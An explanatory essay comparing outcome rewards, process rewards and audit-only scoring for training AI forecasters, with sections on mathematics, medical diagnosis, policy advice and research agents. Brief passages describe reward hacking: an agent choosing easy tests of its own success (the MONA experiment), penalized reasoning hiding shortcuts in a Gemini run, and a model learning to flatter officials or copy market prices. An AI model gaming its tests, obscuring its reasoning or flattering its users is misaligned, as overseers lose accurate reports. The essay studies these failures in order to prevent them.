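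Suppose ten events each have a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. A model that always says 90% has squared errors totaling $9 \times 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.90$, while one that always says 100% totals 1. The 90% forecast is better overall because its error on the one miss is smaller. But if a group contains just these two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their errors are. The 100% forecast is better on nine of the ten events, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

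The larger training runs also needed some process supervision. To stop the model from drifting into gibberish, the researchers deducted points for nonsense or a missing explanation, and their scorer could add points for a good explanation.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model about seven times its size scored 0.211 without this training. The training questions looked only days to several weeks ahead, so the result is only weak evidence about long-range forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) also reports notable improvements from similar training of a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions.

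The best recent evidence for process rewards comes from Chai and colleagues. They gave a 35-billion-parameter model a tool for condensing its research into a summary of its evidence, current probabilities and next steps. They first trained the model to imitate examples of research done this way. Then a model judge that didn't know the outcomes scored each stage of its research for search, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. Fabricating a fact or distorting the summary brought a reward of −1, however good the rest was. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale for two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO (the one DeepSeek used).

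| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with the summary tool | not tested | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After process rewards, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After process rewards, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

The PPO version beat several much larger models on both tests. The process reward accounts for most of its improvement on ForecastBench (0.041 of 0.047) but only 0.015 of 0.074 on the Polymarket questions, where the rest came from the tool and the imitation. With 126 questions, that 0.015 gain could have disappeared if two or three confident forecasts had turned out differently.

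The process reward also worked less reliably without the summary tool, when the judge gave one score to the whole run. In that setup, PPO lowered accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 70% to 65%, although GRPO raised it to 74%.

Chai and colleagues also examined 150 runs by leading models on 30 questions, and found that runs with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes. But the finding also weakens the case for rewarding the reasoning, because if the errors don't affect accuracy, correcting them wouldn't improve forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to decide between these readings.

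The study shows that a process reward can improve forecasts, which was still uncertain after the human tournament. But its main comparison doesn't include a version of the model trained on outcomes, and in the tournament, people rewarded for their process did worse than people rewarded for accuracy. A fair test would start with two copies of the same imitation-trained model and train one with a process reward and the other with an outcome reward.

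AI forecasters as a group have nearly caught up with professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals working for Metaculus beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI forecaster. These results don't isolate the effect of any reward, so they can't settle whether it is better to reward outcomes or reasoning in training.

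They also show how long it takes to tell good forecasters apart by outcomes. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the previous season's comparison used just 99 shared questions and ended with a gap of 1.25 points. Wilson found the change from that season to the next too small to distinguish from chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on that benchmark scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model trained on such questions could do well by learning to copy the price, which would be useless where no market exists. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide the price, because subtracting the market's score from the reward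 would change the reward for every forecast on a question by the same amount.

### Comparing the options

A developer choosing between these approaches can ask whether anyone can check the outcomes, whether anyone can check the steps, and how strongly training will optimize the score.

| Option | What it needs | Main risk | How much optimization it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | Many clear outcomes that the model can't influence | Noise, and right answers reached by bad methods | A lot, if the check is sound |
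| Verified steps | A program or record that settles whether a step is right | True but useless steps | A lot, if useless steps earn nothing |
| Hybrid | Some outcomes and a fairly good judge | The judge's bias, wherever outcomes don't correct it | A moderate amount, more if outcomes carry most of the weight |
| Reasoning score for audit only | A judge, and some outcomes to test the judge | No direct improvement to the model | None needed |

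Hybrids can combine the two signals in different orders. A developer can reward reasoning only when the answer is right, which needs an answer key. Ought suggests a different order for a business adviser. The system first proposes actions that a human supervisor would approve of in advance, and a separate model then predicts which of them will have the best long-term results. The supervisor's judgment limits what the system can do, and the system uses the predictions to choose among options that look about equally good. This makes sense when a strange but profitable action could do serious harm.

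Auditing means scoring the reasoning without training on the score. According to Riehle, the US Defense Intelligence Agency does something similar with its analysts. Reviewers grade a random selection of reports every six months, and the agency publishes the results only in aggregate, to show where analysts need more training. An individual analyst therefore has little to gain from writing for the graders. An AI developer can similarly use low scores to find questions that need a closer look. Keeping the score out of training also avoids the problem in Google's Gemini run, where penalizing the written reasoning made shortcuts harder to see.

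A developer who uses an audit to choose between finished models is still selecting for a high audit score. Picking the best of ten training runs selects for it much more weakly than training on millions of rewards would, but if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the audit looks good, the audit will gradually lose its value as a warning.

The developer also has to test the judge, which can take fewer resolved forecasts than comparing two similar forecasters. If the true correlation between the judge's scores and accuracy is .19, about 76 resolved forecasts give a 95% chance that the measured correlation is positive. If the true correlation is .07, this takes about 550. The developer has to repeat the test whenever training changes how the model writes.

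### Mathematics and medical diagnosis

For mathematics problems with known answers, an outcome reward is the natural starting point, and developers can train heavily on it. It is worth rewarding verified steps too when right answers are rare or when people will rely on the working. For proofs, formal verification allows equally heavy training. A model judge doesn't, so the developer needs to keep improving it as the proofs get harder.

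Medical diagnosis provides usable outcomes, but they come from a biased selection of patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients with a persistent cough have cancer, and doctors biopsy 50 of the 1,000 and find 15 cases. A model trained only on the biopsied patients would learn that 30% of people with this cough have cancer, when the true figure is 2%. Developers should therefore also include patients who had no biopsy and follow them long enough to find out whether they had cancer.

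With such data, a developer can reward accurate probabilities and use patients' records to check the facts in the reasoning. How the model weighs those facts is harder to verify, so a score for that is better used in audits than as a reward. Treatment advice needs more caution than diagnosis, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, and trying a bad one can do harm.

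### Long-range policy advice

Training hard on an overall reasoning score is riskiest for policy advice, which has the weakest outcome signal and few reasoning steps that anyone can verify.

Intelligence agencies have had this problem with human analysts, because their graders don't measure accuracy. In 2010, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said its reports were steadily improving against the official standards. Riehle asks whether the better grades meant the reports were more successful, which can't be determined from the grades alone.

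Reader approval is no substitute for supervising the process or the outcome. In October 1990, a US intelligence estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up and that violence would follow. Riehle considers the estimate well written and accurate, but it had little effect on policy, partly because senior officials thought they knew the country better than the analysts did. A model trained to please those officials would have learned to give them a different forecast.

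A better approach is to attach short-range forecasts to long-range advice. A 20-year plan to cut emissions might depend on how many power plants win approval in the next 12 months, and a developer can score a forecast of that number next year. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly recommends adding forecasting methods to intelligence agencies' existing standards without replacing them. Accurate short-range forecasts don't prove the long-range advice is right, but repeated misses would be a good reason to doubt it.

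### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out studies, and its work includes all these cases. In Ought's example, a system reviews the literature on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It searches for studies, checks whether each one addresses the question and was a randomized trial, and discards those with a high risk of bias. A person can check most of these steps against the papers, so the developer can safely reward them, but the final synthesis depends more on judgment.

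An agent that runs its own experiments often chooses the tests too, as the model in the MONA experiment did, so its reported success is a poor outcome reward. A developer can keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them, and have an overseer approve the choice of measure before any results come in. This approval should not depend on how well the agent later scores, or the agent will again have a reason to choose easy tests.

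Held-back tests still can't measure whether the research question was worth asking, which may take years to become clear. Instead, people can review the agent's proposals and record which ones they rate highly. Once enough of the projects have finished, the record will show whether those ratings were good enough to train on.
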